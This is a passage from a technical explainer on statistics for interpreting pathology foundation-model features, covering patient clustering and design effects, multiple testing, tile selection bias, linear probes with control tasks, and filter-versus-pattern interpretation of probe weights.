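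ICC = (MSb − MSw) / (MSb + (k − 1) · MSw).

With k tiles from every patient, MSb is k times the variance of the patient means, and MSw is the average variance among tiles of the same patient. The ICC is 0 when two tiles from one patient are no more alike than tiles from different patients, and 1 when all of a patient's tiles have the same value.

Economists have long dealt with the same problem in surveys of people from the same village or state. According to Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, the usual formula for the variance of an estimated slope is too small by a factor of roughly

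1 + ρx · ρu · (k − 1),

where ρx is the ICC of one variable and ρu the ICC of the errors left over after fitting the other. When the hypothesis to be tested is that the two variables are unrelated, those errors are simply the second variable's own variation.

Suppose the ICC is 0.5 for feature 17 and 0.6 for mean nuclear area. Their product is 0.30, so the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.30 = 150.7. Dividing the 100,000 tiles by this factor gives an effective sample size of about 664. The smallest correlation that is significant at the 5 percent level, about 1.96/√N, therefore rises from 0.006 to 0.076. A correlation of 0.03 between the feature and nuclear area would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ if the tiles were independent, but with 664 effective tiles the p-value is 0.44.

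Pustejovsky (2018), in *Sampling variance of Pearson r in a two-level design*, derived the design effect for the correlation coefficient. If both variables have the same ICC and the correlation is equally strong within and between patients, the design effect is 1 + (k − 1) · ICC², which agrees with the product above. The better-known design effect for a mean uses ICC instead of ICC². With an ICC of 0.6, it would give an effective sample size of only 333 tiles here, which is too low.

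Pustejovsky also points out that a correlation over all tiles mixes two different correlations. One is between patients: do patients with larger nuclei have higher values of feature 17? The other is within patients: does the feature rise from a tile with small nuclei to a tile with large ones on the same slide? With the invented ICCs of 0.5 and 0.6, the mixture is

r = √(0.5 × 0.6) · r(between) + √(0.5 × 0.4) · r(within).

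A correlation of 0.42 between a feature and nuclear size across all tiles can come from a correlation of 0.60 between patients and 0.20 within them, or from 0.20 between patients and 0.70 within them. In the second case, the feature follows nuclear size closely from tile to tile but hardly separates patients with large nuclei from patients with small ones. A study should report both correlations. The one within patients is especially useful because the slide's overall staining is the same for all tiles being compared.

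A practical way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole patients. The program draws 200 patients at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation using all tiles from each patient drawn. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI* obtains the interval for its ICC this way. But neither resampling nor a corrected standard error can make up for having too few patients. Cameron and Miller warn that their methods become unreliable with few groups, which can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. Many pathology studies have that few patients, even with millions of tiles.

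### Thousands of features at once

A study that correlates 2,048 features with 50 tissue descriptors, such as nuclear area, runs 102,400 tests. Even if no feature were related to any descriptor, about 5,120 of those tests would be significant at the 5 percent level.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be below about 0.0000005, and with 200 patients the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.14 to roughly 0.35. The correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real associations of moderate strength.

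Foroughi pour and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as does *TuMAP*. It allows some false hits but limits their share. The procedure sorts all p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/102,400, and accepts every result up to and including that rank. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted results should be false, so a list of 10,000 accepted correlations may contain around 500 that are due to chance.

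The features are also correlated with one another. In lung adenocarcinoma, Foroughi pour and colleagues found significant correlations in 83.9 percent of all pairs of features. If one feature correlates with nuclear area by chance in a particular set of patients, the features correlated with it will tend to do so too. The expected number of false hits is still 5,120, but the actual number could be much smaller or much larger, and a long list of features that correlate with nuclear area may result from a single chance correlation.

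Permutation testing accounts for this dependence. The program shuffles the descriptors among patients, keeping each patient's features together, then recomputes all 102,400 correlations and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, an observed correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds at least 950 of the recorded values. Computing a separate p-value for each correlation would take far longer, because the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. Ndubuisi first ran 44 tests with 200 shuffles each, and all 44 returned 0.005, the lowest possible value. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold for 102,400 tests would require more than two million shuffles.

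With many slides, the opposite problem appears and nearly everything is significant. In the breast cancer slides, more than 1,800 of the 2,048 features differed between tumor and neighboring normal tissue, even after correction. Ndubuisi found that 98.6 percent of tested genes passed the correction in an analysis of 285 breast cancer patients. At that rate, six genes picked at random will all pass about 92 percent of the time, so it means little that a method "recovers" six well-known cancer genes. Researchers can instead test whether a correlation exceeds some useful size, not merely zero. Foroughi pour and colleagues did this when they looked for features similar to their feature 983, and found 105 whose correlation with it was significantly stronger than 0.5.

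Selecting the feature with the strongest correlation also inflates that correlation. Among 2,048 independent features with no relation to nuclear area, the strongest correlation in 200 patients would typically be about 0.25. A second cohort solves this problem if the researchers choose the feature, expected sign, descriptor and pooling beforehand, because they then run only one test, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive.

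Testing a result on the same data used to select it proves very little. In colon cancer, for example, Foroughi pour and colleagues found 87 genes that correlated with a combination of features, averaged the expression of those genes, and reported that the average correlated with the same combination at 0.33. A correlation was almost certain because the genes had been chosen for correlating with that combination.

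### Feature 983 and cell density

Feature 983, the study's main example, differed between breast tumors and normal breast tissue, and it correlated with the cell density that Cellpose measured. TCGA contains both formalin-fixed and frozen slides. The researchers also tested the feature on lung slides from a separate collection, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC).

| Slides | Correlation of feature 983 with cell density | Variance in common (r²) |
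|---|---|---|
| Breast, frozen (TCGA) | 0.69 | 48% |
| Breast, formalin-fixed (TCGA) | 0.24 | 6% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, frozen (TCGA) | 0.28 | 8% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, formalin-fixed (TCGA) | 0.61 | 37% |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma (CPTAC) | 0.41 | 17% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma (CPTAC) | 0.21 | 4% |

The correlation of 0.69 is good evidence that feature 983 and cell density are associated in frozen breast slides. It may be somewhat too high for tumors alone, because the frozen set appears to include normal tissue, and pooling two kinds of tissue can strengthen a correlation. The formalin-fixed set contains only tumors, and there the feature shares 6 percent of its variance with cell density. Chance is an implausible explanation for that association (p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹³), but estimating cell density from feature 983 on these slides would be little more accurate than guessing the average.

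In the lung slides, the correlation is higher for fixed tissue than for frozen, so the feature does not simply work on frozen tissue and fail on fixed. The gap between 0.28 and 0.61 is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the correlations and their p-values imply roughly 900 frozen and 300 fixed slides, and a difference that large would be very rare with samples of that size. The strength of the association therefore depends on the cancer and the preparation in a way that could not have been predicted from the breast results.

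In CPTAC, the association has the same sign and is clearly significant, but it is weak. The p-value for adenocarcinoma implies about 1,100 slides, which the researchers treated as independent although one patient can have several. This probably does not overturn the result, because even if every patient had supplied four nearly identical slides, a correlation of 0.21 over the remaining 275 patients would have a p-value below 0.001. Foroughi pour and colleagues conclude that feature 983 encodes cellularity in both collections. That is fair for the frozen breast slides but too strong for CPTAC, where 96 percent of the variance is unexplained. Some of that variance will be counting error, and the rest may come from other tissue properties to which the feature responds.

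Example images can hide how weak an association is. The study shows tiles from slides with very high and very low values of feature 983, as most such papers do. If the values are normally distributed, then even with a correlation of 0.24, the 1 percent of slides with the highest feature values would differ from the 1 percent with the lowest by nearly 1.3 standard deviations of cell density on average. A pathologist comparing the two groups would see more crowded cells in one and might well approve "cell density" as the feature's name.

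A check with other networks is more reassuring. Feature 983 in breast cancer could be reconstructed from the features of two other networks, ResNet152 and DenseNet201, with an R² above 0.95. The information in it is therefore not specific to InceptionV3, although the other networks may not have a single feature that matches it.

### When two measurements of one property disagree

In colon cancer, feature 983 does not correlate with cell density. Foroughi pour and colleagues therefore took the 105 features related to it and kept the 52 that separated colon tumors from normal colon. They then computed the first principal component of those 52, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. Its correlation with cell density was 0.22 using cell counts from Cellpose and 0.43 using counts from HoVer-Net.

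Both numbers support an association, and the researchers are right to infer that different sets of features correlate with cell density in breast and colon. But the coefficient was twice as large with HoVer-Net as with Cellpose. If random counting error were the only cause, the reliability of Cellpose's counts would have to be about a quarter of HoVer-Net's. Another possible explanation is that HoVer-Net's errors happen to vary with the component.

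The disagreement over the immune features is more confusing. The researchers first found 19 features that correlated with immune-related genes in cancers of the digestive tract. In colon cancer, they then compared these features with HoVer-Net's count of inflammatory cells on the slide and with an earlier molecular estimate of the share of white blood cells in the sample. The average correlation strength was 0.45 with the count and 0.29 with the molecular estimate.

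| | HoVer-Net count | Molecular estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 179 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| First principal component of all 19 features | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Feature 179 correlates far more strongly with the count than the combination of all 19 features does, but the combination correlates twice as strongly with the molecular estimate. The researchers write that the combination separates slides more strongly than individual features do, but the table supports this only for the molecular estimate. One of the numbers may be a misprint, because the p-value reported with the correlation of 0.17 would require about 2,400 slides, while the other colon correlations imply between 850 and 1,000. With 850 to 1,000 slides, a correlation of about 0.27 would fit the p-value, and feature 179 would still be well ahead on the count.

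Part of the disagreement may come from using the median. Lymphocytes often cluster, and a slide on which they fill 40 percent of the tiles and are absent from the rest has a median count of zero. A molecular estimate reflects all the cells in a piece of tissue. HoVer-Net also makes classification errors, and it frequently labeled lymphocytes as dead cells in the CPTAC adenocarcinomas. Pathologists who viewed tiles with high and low values confirmed that both feature 179 and the component followed immune infiltration. This supports the general name "immune cells" but does not establish whether either feature measures the number of immune cells, their share of all cells or how they cluster.

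None of these correlations used a grading or diagnostic model, and a classifier built on this encoder might give feature 983 a weight of zero. Foroughi pour and colleagues consider it an advantage that they can interpret features without first training a classifier, and acknowledge that correlation is not causation.

### Measuring nuclei in the highest-scoring tiles

In a common variant, researchers pick the tiles that a trained classifier scored highest for each class, measure the nuclei in them and compare the classes. For *HRDPath*, a recent model that predicts a DNA repair defect from tumor slides, researchers reported measurements of this kind, including cell proportions, nuclear area and cell density in high-attention regions.

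In *Real-World Benchmarking and Validation of Foundation Model Transformers for Endometrial Cancer Subtyping*, Wagner, Cosgrove and colleagues (2025) examined models that sort cancers of the uterine lining into four molecular subtypes. For each subtype, they took the 10 slides with the highest predictions and the 8 highest-scoring tiles from each slide, 80 tiles in total. They then used HoVer-Net to outline and classify the nuclei. In the tiles for the subtype with abnormal p53, a protein that normally suppresses tumors, 82 percent of the cells were tumor cells and fewer than 2 percent were inflammatory. In the tiles for the subtype with mutations in the gene *POLE*, 38 percent were tumor cells and 16 percent were inflammatory. The tumor nuclei were significantly larger in the p53 subtype than in any other.

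Tiles from the p53 subtype could have larger nuclei even if the model doesn't use nuclear size to identify that subtype. The tiles came from slides that the model had classified correctly, so the comparison is between four groups of tumors that do belong to different subtypes. If tumors with abnormal p53 have larger nuclei, almost any selection of tumor tiles from those slides will have larger nuclei too.

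For example, one of the two invented graders responds to nuclear size and the other to the darkness of the stain. Suppose that tumor nuclei average 70 square microns in high-grade patients and 50 in low-grade patients, and that both graders classify the test slides correctly. Nuclei might average 85 square microns in the size-based grader's highest-scoring high-grade tiles and 40 in its most typical low-grade tiles. For the stain-based grader, the averages would be about 70 and 50, as long as dark tiles do not have unusually large nuclei for their grade. Both comparisons show a large difference in the expected direction, even though the stain-based grader does not respond to nuclear size.

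Comparing high-grade tiles with randomly chosen tumor tiles from the same slides would distinguish the size-based grader from the stain-based one. For the size-based grader, the measured size averages 85 square microns in the high-grade tiles and 70 in the random tiles. For the stain-based grader, it averages 70 in both. The random tiles should contain a similar proportion of tumor, since otherwise the comparison mainly shows that the classifier selects tumor over stroma. Wagner and colleagues describe no such control tiles in their main text. They caution that attention maps are not causal explanations, but add that quantitative measurements reduce the risk of over-interpretation. The measurements describe the selected tiles more precisely than a pathologist's impression would, but without control tiles they are no better at explaining why the model selected them.

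The comparison can still reveal a bad model. If the highest-scoring tiles for the p53 subtype had been mostly scar tissue or folds, that would have been a reason to distrust the model.

The number of tiles also makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Each subtype has 80 tiles, eight from each of 10 slides. For a comparison of averages, the design effect uses the ICC rather than its square, so an assumed ICC of 0.5 for nuclear area gives 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 80 tiles would then provide about as much information as 18 independent tiles.

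*Correlating nuclear morphometric patterns with estrogen receptor status in breast cancer pathologic specimens* (Rawat, Ruderman and colleagues, 2018) used an early version of the method. Its network received a map of the size, shape and orientation of each nucleus, instead of an image, and predicted whether the tumor had estrogen receptors. This unusual input prevented the network from responding to color, except where color had affected the outlines of the nuclei. The researchers then cut the training images from 57 patients into 11,161 patches, ranked them by predicted receptor status and divided them into 15 groups. Nuclei were larger and more variable in the patches predicted to be receptor-negative.

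The network received only nuclear measurements and positions, so its prediction must have come from them. But nuclear area, perimeter and spacing vary together, so the ranking cannot show which of these the network responded to. The standard errors treat the 744 patches in each group as independent observations, although they all come from the same 57 patients.

Choosing tiles by their score also invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume that researchers fixed the comparison before seeing the data. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this when testing whether a high-attention tile differs from normal tissue. The method picks a high-attention tile and, as its reference, a representative of similar normal tiles. Because both choices depend on the data, the p-value is the probability of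 a difference at least as large among only the datasets that would have led to the same choices. In tests on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, this kept the false positive rate at the intended level. A significant result means only that the tile differs from its normal reference in some way.

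## Predicting a tissue property from the whole representation

Testing features one at a time can miss a property that the representation as a whole captures. Suppose 64 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.10 with mean nuclear area. With 200 patients, most of them would fall below the significance threshold of 0.14, even before correction for multiple testing. Because the features are uncorrelated, the shares of variance they explain add up, so the best weighted sum of all 64 explains 64 × 0.10² = 64 percent of the variance in nuclear area and correlates with it at 0.80.

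The usual training tasks don't require a property to occupy a single column. Rotating the axes of the representation can spread nuclear area from one column over hundreds, but it leaves all distances between tiles unchanged, and a linear last layer can produce the same scores if its weights are rotated too.

Single features also mix properties. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked at image patches with very high and very low values of each of the 384 features of PLUTO, a foundation model from PathAI. Feature 27 was higher for larger cells, for purple backgrounds and for cells that were not elongated. Most other features were similarly mixed, and the researchers tried to separate the properties with a sparse autoencoder.

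### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe predicts the descriptor of a tile from all the features at once, with the same kind of formula as the classifier's last layer:

ŷ = w·z + b,

where z is the tile's representation. The fit changes only w and b. Ordinary least squares chooses them to minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². With hundreds of correlated features this also fits a lot of noise, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights:

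ridge (L2): Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

lasso (L1): Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|.

Ridge regression shrinks all the weights and tends to divide the weight among correlated features. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ strengthens the penalty.

In the constructed example, the researchers choose λ by splitting the 150 training patients again. They use only those 150 patients to compute the averages and standard deviations for rescaling the features. All 500 tiles from a patient stay on the same side of every split.

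The usual score on the test patients is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the measured values in the test set. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than ȳ, and negative for anything worse. Many papers report only the correlation r between predicted and measured values, which ignores errors of scale and constant shifts. Suppose nuclear area has a standard deviation of 15 square microns, and well-calibrated predictions reach r = 0.80 and R² = 0.64. If a new scanner raised every prediction by 15 square microns, r would still be 0.80, but R² would drop to −0.36. On any test set, R² is at most r², and a large gap between them means that the probe orders the tiles correctly but gets the sizes wrong.

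Random errors in the measured areas lower a probe's score. If the measurements have a reliability of 0.70, even a probe that recovered the true areas exactly would reach only r = √0.70 ≈ 0.84. Errors that depend on the staining can raise the score, because the encoder receives the same image as the segmentation software and the probe can learn to predict those errors.

### Nuclear size in the PLUTO encoder

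In an early regression experiment of this kind, Le and colleagues sampled 100 cancer cells and 100 fibroblasts from each of 362 breast, 130 lung and 324 prostate slides from TCGA. They cut a patch 56 microns wide around each cell and ran it through PLUTO, which divides a patch into small squares and computes 384 numbers for each square. They averaged the numbers for the four central squares, which together span 8 microns, about the width of a nucleus. They fitted linear probes to predict nine measurements of the central nucleus from these averages. The lasso probes reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.91 on the test patches. The table lists a selection of the results.

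| Property of the nucleus | Breast, lasso | Breast, ridge | Prostate, lasso | Fitted on breast, tested on prostate, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Long axis | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Short axis | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Color saturation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Orientation (cosine) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.68 for area corresponds to an R² of at most 0.46, and a correlation of 0.78 to an R² of at most 0.61. So the representation predicts nuclear area fairly well but leaves much of the variance unexplained.

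The test set consisted of 20 percent of the patches, and the paper does not mention keeping all patches from a slide or patient in the same set. If the researchers drew the test patches at random, a typical slide had about 160 patches in the training set and 40 in the test set. A probe could then gain accuracy by identifying the slide and predicting its average nuclear size. It would have enough weights to do so, because a linear function of 384 features plus a constant can generally match any 385 values, and there were only 362 breast slides. The penalty makes an exact match unlikely, but a partial one would still help. For example, if a quarter of the variance in nuclear area lay between slides, a probe that identified only the slide would reach a correlation of 0.50.

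The transfer from breast to prostate is better evidence, because no prostate slide contributed to the breast probe. The breast probe's correlation on prostate nuclei was 0.62, slightly higher than that of the probe fitted on prostate. This is probably because the penalty had the same strength for both probes and left the prostate probe with 23 nonzero weights for area, compared with 42 for the breast probe. Le and colleagues conclude that the same directions in the representation encode nuclear properties in different organs. The correlations support this for the ranking of the nuclei, but showing that the breast probe gives correct sizes in prostate tissue would require R² or an average error.

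Whichever organ is tested, a probe could also achieve a high correlation with nuclear area by recognizing cell type alone. Every slide supplied equal numbers of cancer cells and fibroblasts, and each reported correlation covers both together. Suppose cancer nuclei average 60 square microns and fibroblast nuclei 36, with a standard deviation of 13 within each type. A probe that identified the cell type perfectly but had no other information about size would predict 60 or 36 for every nucleus. The variance between types is 12² = 144 and the variance within them is 13² = 169, so the correlation between predicted and actual area would be √(144/313) = 0.68. These numbers are invented, but Le and colleagues report the same correlation for breast.

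The results give some reason to suspect that cell type contributed. Fibroblast nuclei are typically long and thin, so they should differ from cancer cell nuclei more in the short axis than in the long one. The probes predicted the short axis better in all three organs. But blur or segmentation errors could produce the same pattern. Calculating the correlations separately for cancer cells and fibroblasts would show whether cell type contributed.

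Orientation is the most convincing result in the table, although its correlations are only moderate. Neither cell type nor staining determines which way a nucleus points, so the probe must have used some geometric information, either from the nucleus itself or from the fibers around it, since fibroblasts often lie parallel to the fibers.

### Comparisons of newer encoders

Most recent benchmarks test whether a probe can identify a cell's type, which is easier to compare across organs than its size. *CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 frozen encoders on about 7 million cells in 25 tissue sections from 11 organs. The cell-type labels came from Xenium, which locates RNA molecules in the tissue, so they did not depend on how the cells look in H&E. A linear probe sorted the cells into nine types using the encoder's values at the center of each nucleus. Its score was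 macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all nine types, which counts rare types as much as common ones. The F1 score for one type is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct, false and missed identifications.

The table lists macro-F1, in percent, for some of the encoders at 20×. In the "same section" test, the probe was fitted to cells from one region of a section and tested on cells outside that region. The other tests held out either a whole section of an organ that was also in the training data, or every section of an organ.

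| Encoder | Same section | New section, familiar organ | New organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-1 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| UNI2 | 36.4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Virchow2 | 36.2 | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 31.8 | 24.1 | 21.2 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L (general images) | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| OmiCLIP | 29.2 | 19.4 | 15.9 |

Every encoder in the table scored lower on new sections. Zhao and colleagues advise against comparing the columns directly, because the tests differ in training data and averaging method. Still, a test within one section cannot replace a test on new patients. Virchow2 was close to the best encoder within sections but fell further behind UNI2 on new ones. OmiCLIP, trained on tissue images together with gene data, scored below a network for general images in all three tests.

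All 30 encoders scored higher with values read from the center of the nucleus than with the average over the whole tile. For H-Optimus-1, using the tile average lowered the within-section score from 36.7 to 27.0. Magnification had less effect. Within sections, scores at 20× were 99.6 percent of those at 40×, and scores at 10× were 92.9 percent.

Lou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Fine-Grained Cell Representations via Soft-Interior Rim Dense-Grid Pooling*, changed only how they extracted the values for each nucleus. They moved the encoder's grid in half steps, weighted each grid position by how much of it the nucleus covers, and added separate averages for the nucleus's rim. Across six encoders and four datasets, balanced accuracy (the average share of each cell type that the probe identifies) rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from two colorectal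 datasets, and on one of these UNI improved from 72.6 to 83.0 percent. Scores hardly changed on another dataset. A low probe score can therefore mean that the researchers lost information by averaging, even though the encoder had captured it.

This method would be a poor choice for probing nuclear area, though, because the outline that determines the measured area would also determine which grid positions enter the representation. In nuclei less than 17 pixels wide, the wider of the two rims covers the whole nucleus, so the average over that rim equals the average over the nucleus. The probe could use this equality to predict size even if the encoder did not represent size.

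*Prognostic RNA-splicing archetypes in breast cancer identified by extended pre-training* (Fournier, Haefliger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question about feature 17. The researchers used linear regression to predict 131 descriptors of color, texture, shape and cell composition from six encoders. Their patches were about 100 microns wide and came from 7 patients with HER2-positive breast cancer and 92 with triple-negative breast cancer. Most encoders performed similarly. Color and texture were easier to predict than nuclear shape and size, and properties of the whole patch were easier to predict than those of the nuclei. Color was also easier to predict than size in the PLUTO results.

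Part of that order may come from the data. The HER2 images had pixels 1 micron wide, so a typical nucleus was only about 8 pixels across before the researchers enlarged the patches. This gave both the encoder and the segmentation software little detail. Fournier and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, and their description of the regression does not mention keeping each patient in one fold. Splitting patches at random would raise the score for color most, because patches from one slide share their staining. The researchers also found that patches from different patients formed separate clusters in UNI's representation, and suspected staining as a cause.

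Scores for cell composition are often modest. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026), ridge probes predicted cell-type proportions with median correlations between 0.25 and 0.36. The best encoder, UNI2-h, thus explained at most 13 percent of the variance. The reference proportions came from gene measurements, which distinguish cell states that may look the same in H&E.

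The encoder that scores best on other benchmarks may not be the best one for predicting morphology. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) used fluorescence images of cultured cells to compare crops that included the background with images of the isolated cell. On two of its datasets, the crops did as well as or better than the isolated cells at matching repeats of the same experiment, but ridge probes predicted standard shape and texture measurements better from the isolated cells.

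### Scores to compare the probe with

A probe can reach a high score on data that contain nothing to find. Suppose all 384 features are random noise and a researcher fits them by least squares to the nuclear areas of 500 independent tiles. The expected R² on those same tiles is

384 / (500 − 1) = 0.77,

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. Each additional feature lets the fit absorb another 1/499 of the variance on average. On new tiles the same probe would do far worse than guessing the mean. For normally distributed noise, the expected R² is about −3.4. With 100,000 independent tiles, the in-sample figure would fall to 0.004, but tiles from 200 patients are not independent. At the slide level there are more features than patients, and the in-sample R² is 1 whatever the descriptor.

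Testing on held-out patients removes this inflation, and shuffling the descriptors can confirm that it is gone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the target values 10 times and refits the probe each time. It then reports the error reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average error after shuffling. If a probe missed nuclear area by 8 square microns on average, and by 12 after shuffling, the error reduction would be 0.33.

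For tissue, the shuffling should account for how tiles are grouped by patient. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two suitable controls for language models, where the groups are positions in a chain of reasoning. In the constructed example, one control assigns each patient a random nuclear area and gives it to all 500 of that patient's tiles. A probe can predict this value only by identifying the patient, so it should fail on new patients. If it succeeds, some patients probably have tiles in both the training and test sets.

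The other control shuffles the real nuclear areas among each patient's tiles. This preserves each patient's average but breaks the link between a tile and its nuclei. A probe can still score well on this control if it predicts which patients have large nuclei, perhaps from the staining. Any advantage of the real probe over this control comes from differences between tiles of the same patient.

Controls with random labels go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun or verb. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

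| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task but was far better at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation. Making the network smaller reduced this memorization. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, did not do so reliably. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

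*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a representation that identifies each word makes it easy to learn a random label for that word. The same objection applies in pathology. Grisi and colleagues found that the medical center could be predicted almost perfectly from the representations of slide-level encoders. If a random value per patient is easy to learn when the data are split by tile, the cause may be that the encoder identifies patients well. Splitting by patient would fix that, but a less flexible probe would not.

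Beating shuffled data is still a low bar. As Ndubuisi notes for gene activity, it does not establish that morphology is responsible for the prediction. Simpler predictors make for a harder comparison:

- *Raw color.* The probe receives only the average and standard deviation of red, green and blue in each tile. More nuclei mean more hematoxylin, so these six numbers may already predict cell density. If they reach an R² of 0.50 on held-out patients and the representation reaches 0.55, the representation has added little.
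- *An untrained network.* The probe receives the output of the same encoder with random weights. Random filters still pass on information about color and edges, and the difference from the trained encoder measures what training added.
- *An encoder for ordinary photographs.* In *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), probes predicted where in the tissue certain cell identities occur. They scored between 0.44 and 0.54 with pathology encoders and 0.33 to 0.35 with encoders for natural images. Pathology training helped, but a large part of the score did not require it.

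Le and colleagues report none of these baselines. They would have been especially useful for nuclear color, because the average color of the pixels in the middle of the patch should predict it well without any network.

If a small neural network probe predicts nuclear area much better than a linear probe on held-out patients, the representation contains the information in a nonlinear form. The grader in the constructed example has only mean pooling and a linear last layer after the encoder, so it could not use that form directly, and a linear probe suits it better. The linear probe's result also carries over from tiles to slides, because applying the probe to the average of 500 tile representations gives the average of its 500 predictions.

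### Weights and patterns

After fitting a successful probe, it is tempting to look up the features with the largest weights and call them the nuclear-size features. This can go badly wrong. Suppose feature 17 is the sum of nuclear area and stain darkness, and feature 40 is stain darkness alone. Suppose also that area and darkness are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The best probe subtracts one feature from the other:

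ŷ = feature 17 − feature 40 = nuclear area.

The two weights are equally large, but feature 40 contains no information about nuclear area. The probe uses it to cancel the stain's contribution to feature 17.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same situation with a brain signal and a heartbeat. In another example, one recording channel correlates with the experimental condition at 0.83 and a second at only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter because they extract the signal from the data. They distinguish this filter from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

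A filter can be converted into a pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula for several signals at once. For a single property it reduces to

aⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ),

the covariance of feature j with the probe's prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. In the invented example, a is 1 for feature 17 and 0 for feature 40, as it should be.

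With ordinary least squares, the errors of the fit are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so a feature's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the measured descriptor. The pattern is then the list of single-feature covariances, which researchers could have computed without a probe. With ridge or lasso, the penalty makes the two lists differ somewhat. Single-feature correlations are therefore still the right way to find which features vary with nuclear area, while the probe is the right way to find how well all the features together predict it. A pattern also has the same weaknesses as any correlation. If darkness and nuclear area were correlated in the data, feature 40 would have a nonzero value too.

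Small weights are also hard to interpret. If two features are nearly identical, the lasso may keep one and set the other to zero, even though both track nuclear area equally well. The 42 nonzero weights for area in Le and colleagues' breast probe are therefore not a count of the features that carry information about nuclear size. The ridge probe's higher correlation suggests that some of the other 342 features contained useful information. The count also depends on the descriptor's units, because a fixed lasso penalty leaves more nonzero weights for a descriptor with a wide numerical range than for one with a narrow range. This may partly explain why area had 42 nonzero weights and the cosine of the orientation, which lies between −1 and 1, had 9.

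### Several descriptors at once

Nuclear area, perimeter and the two axes overlap so much that four separate probes would largely repeat one another. Canonical correlation analysis treats them together. It looks for a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the descriptors that correlate as strongly as possible:

maximize r(u·z, v·y),

where y is now a list of descriptors, and u and v are the two sets of weights. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. If four size descriptors produce one strong pair and three weak ones, the representation and the descriptors share roughly one dimension of size. Canonical correlation can also find a combination that no single descriptor captures, such as nuclei that are large for their perimeter.

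The extra freedom makes overfitting worse. With 384 features and 200 slides, the first canonical correlation is 1 for any descriptors, even random numbers. Even with 500 independent tiles, 384 noise features and 12 noise descriptors would typically produce a first correlation above 0.9. Researchers therefore need to penalize the weights, fit them on the training patients and compute the correlation on the held-out patients.

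The result can also be hard to interpret because both sets of weights are filters. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces, warns that a large filter coefficient does not mean that a channel resembles the combined signal. The correlations of each feature and each descriptor with the weighted sums are safer to interpret. The analysis also tends to put whatever is easiest to predict first. If the descriptors include stain color, the first pair may consist mostly of color, and nuclear size may appear only in a later pair that few people examine. For a question about nuclear size, it is better to leave the color descriptors out and test their influence separately.

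## Splitting the representation into sparse features and naming them

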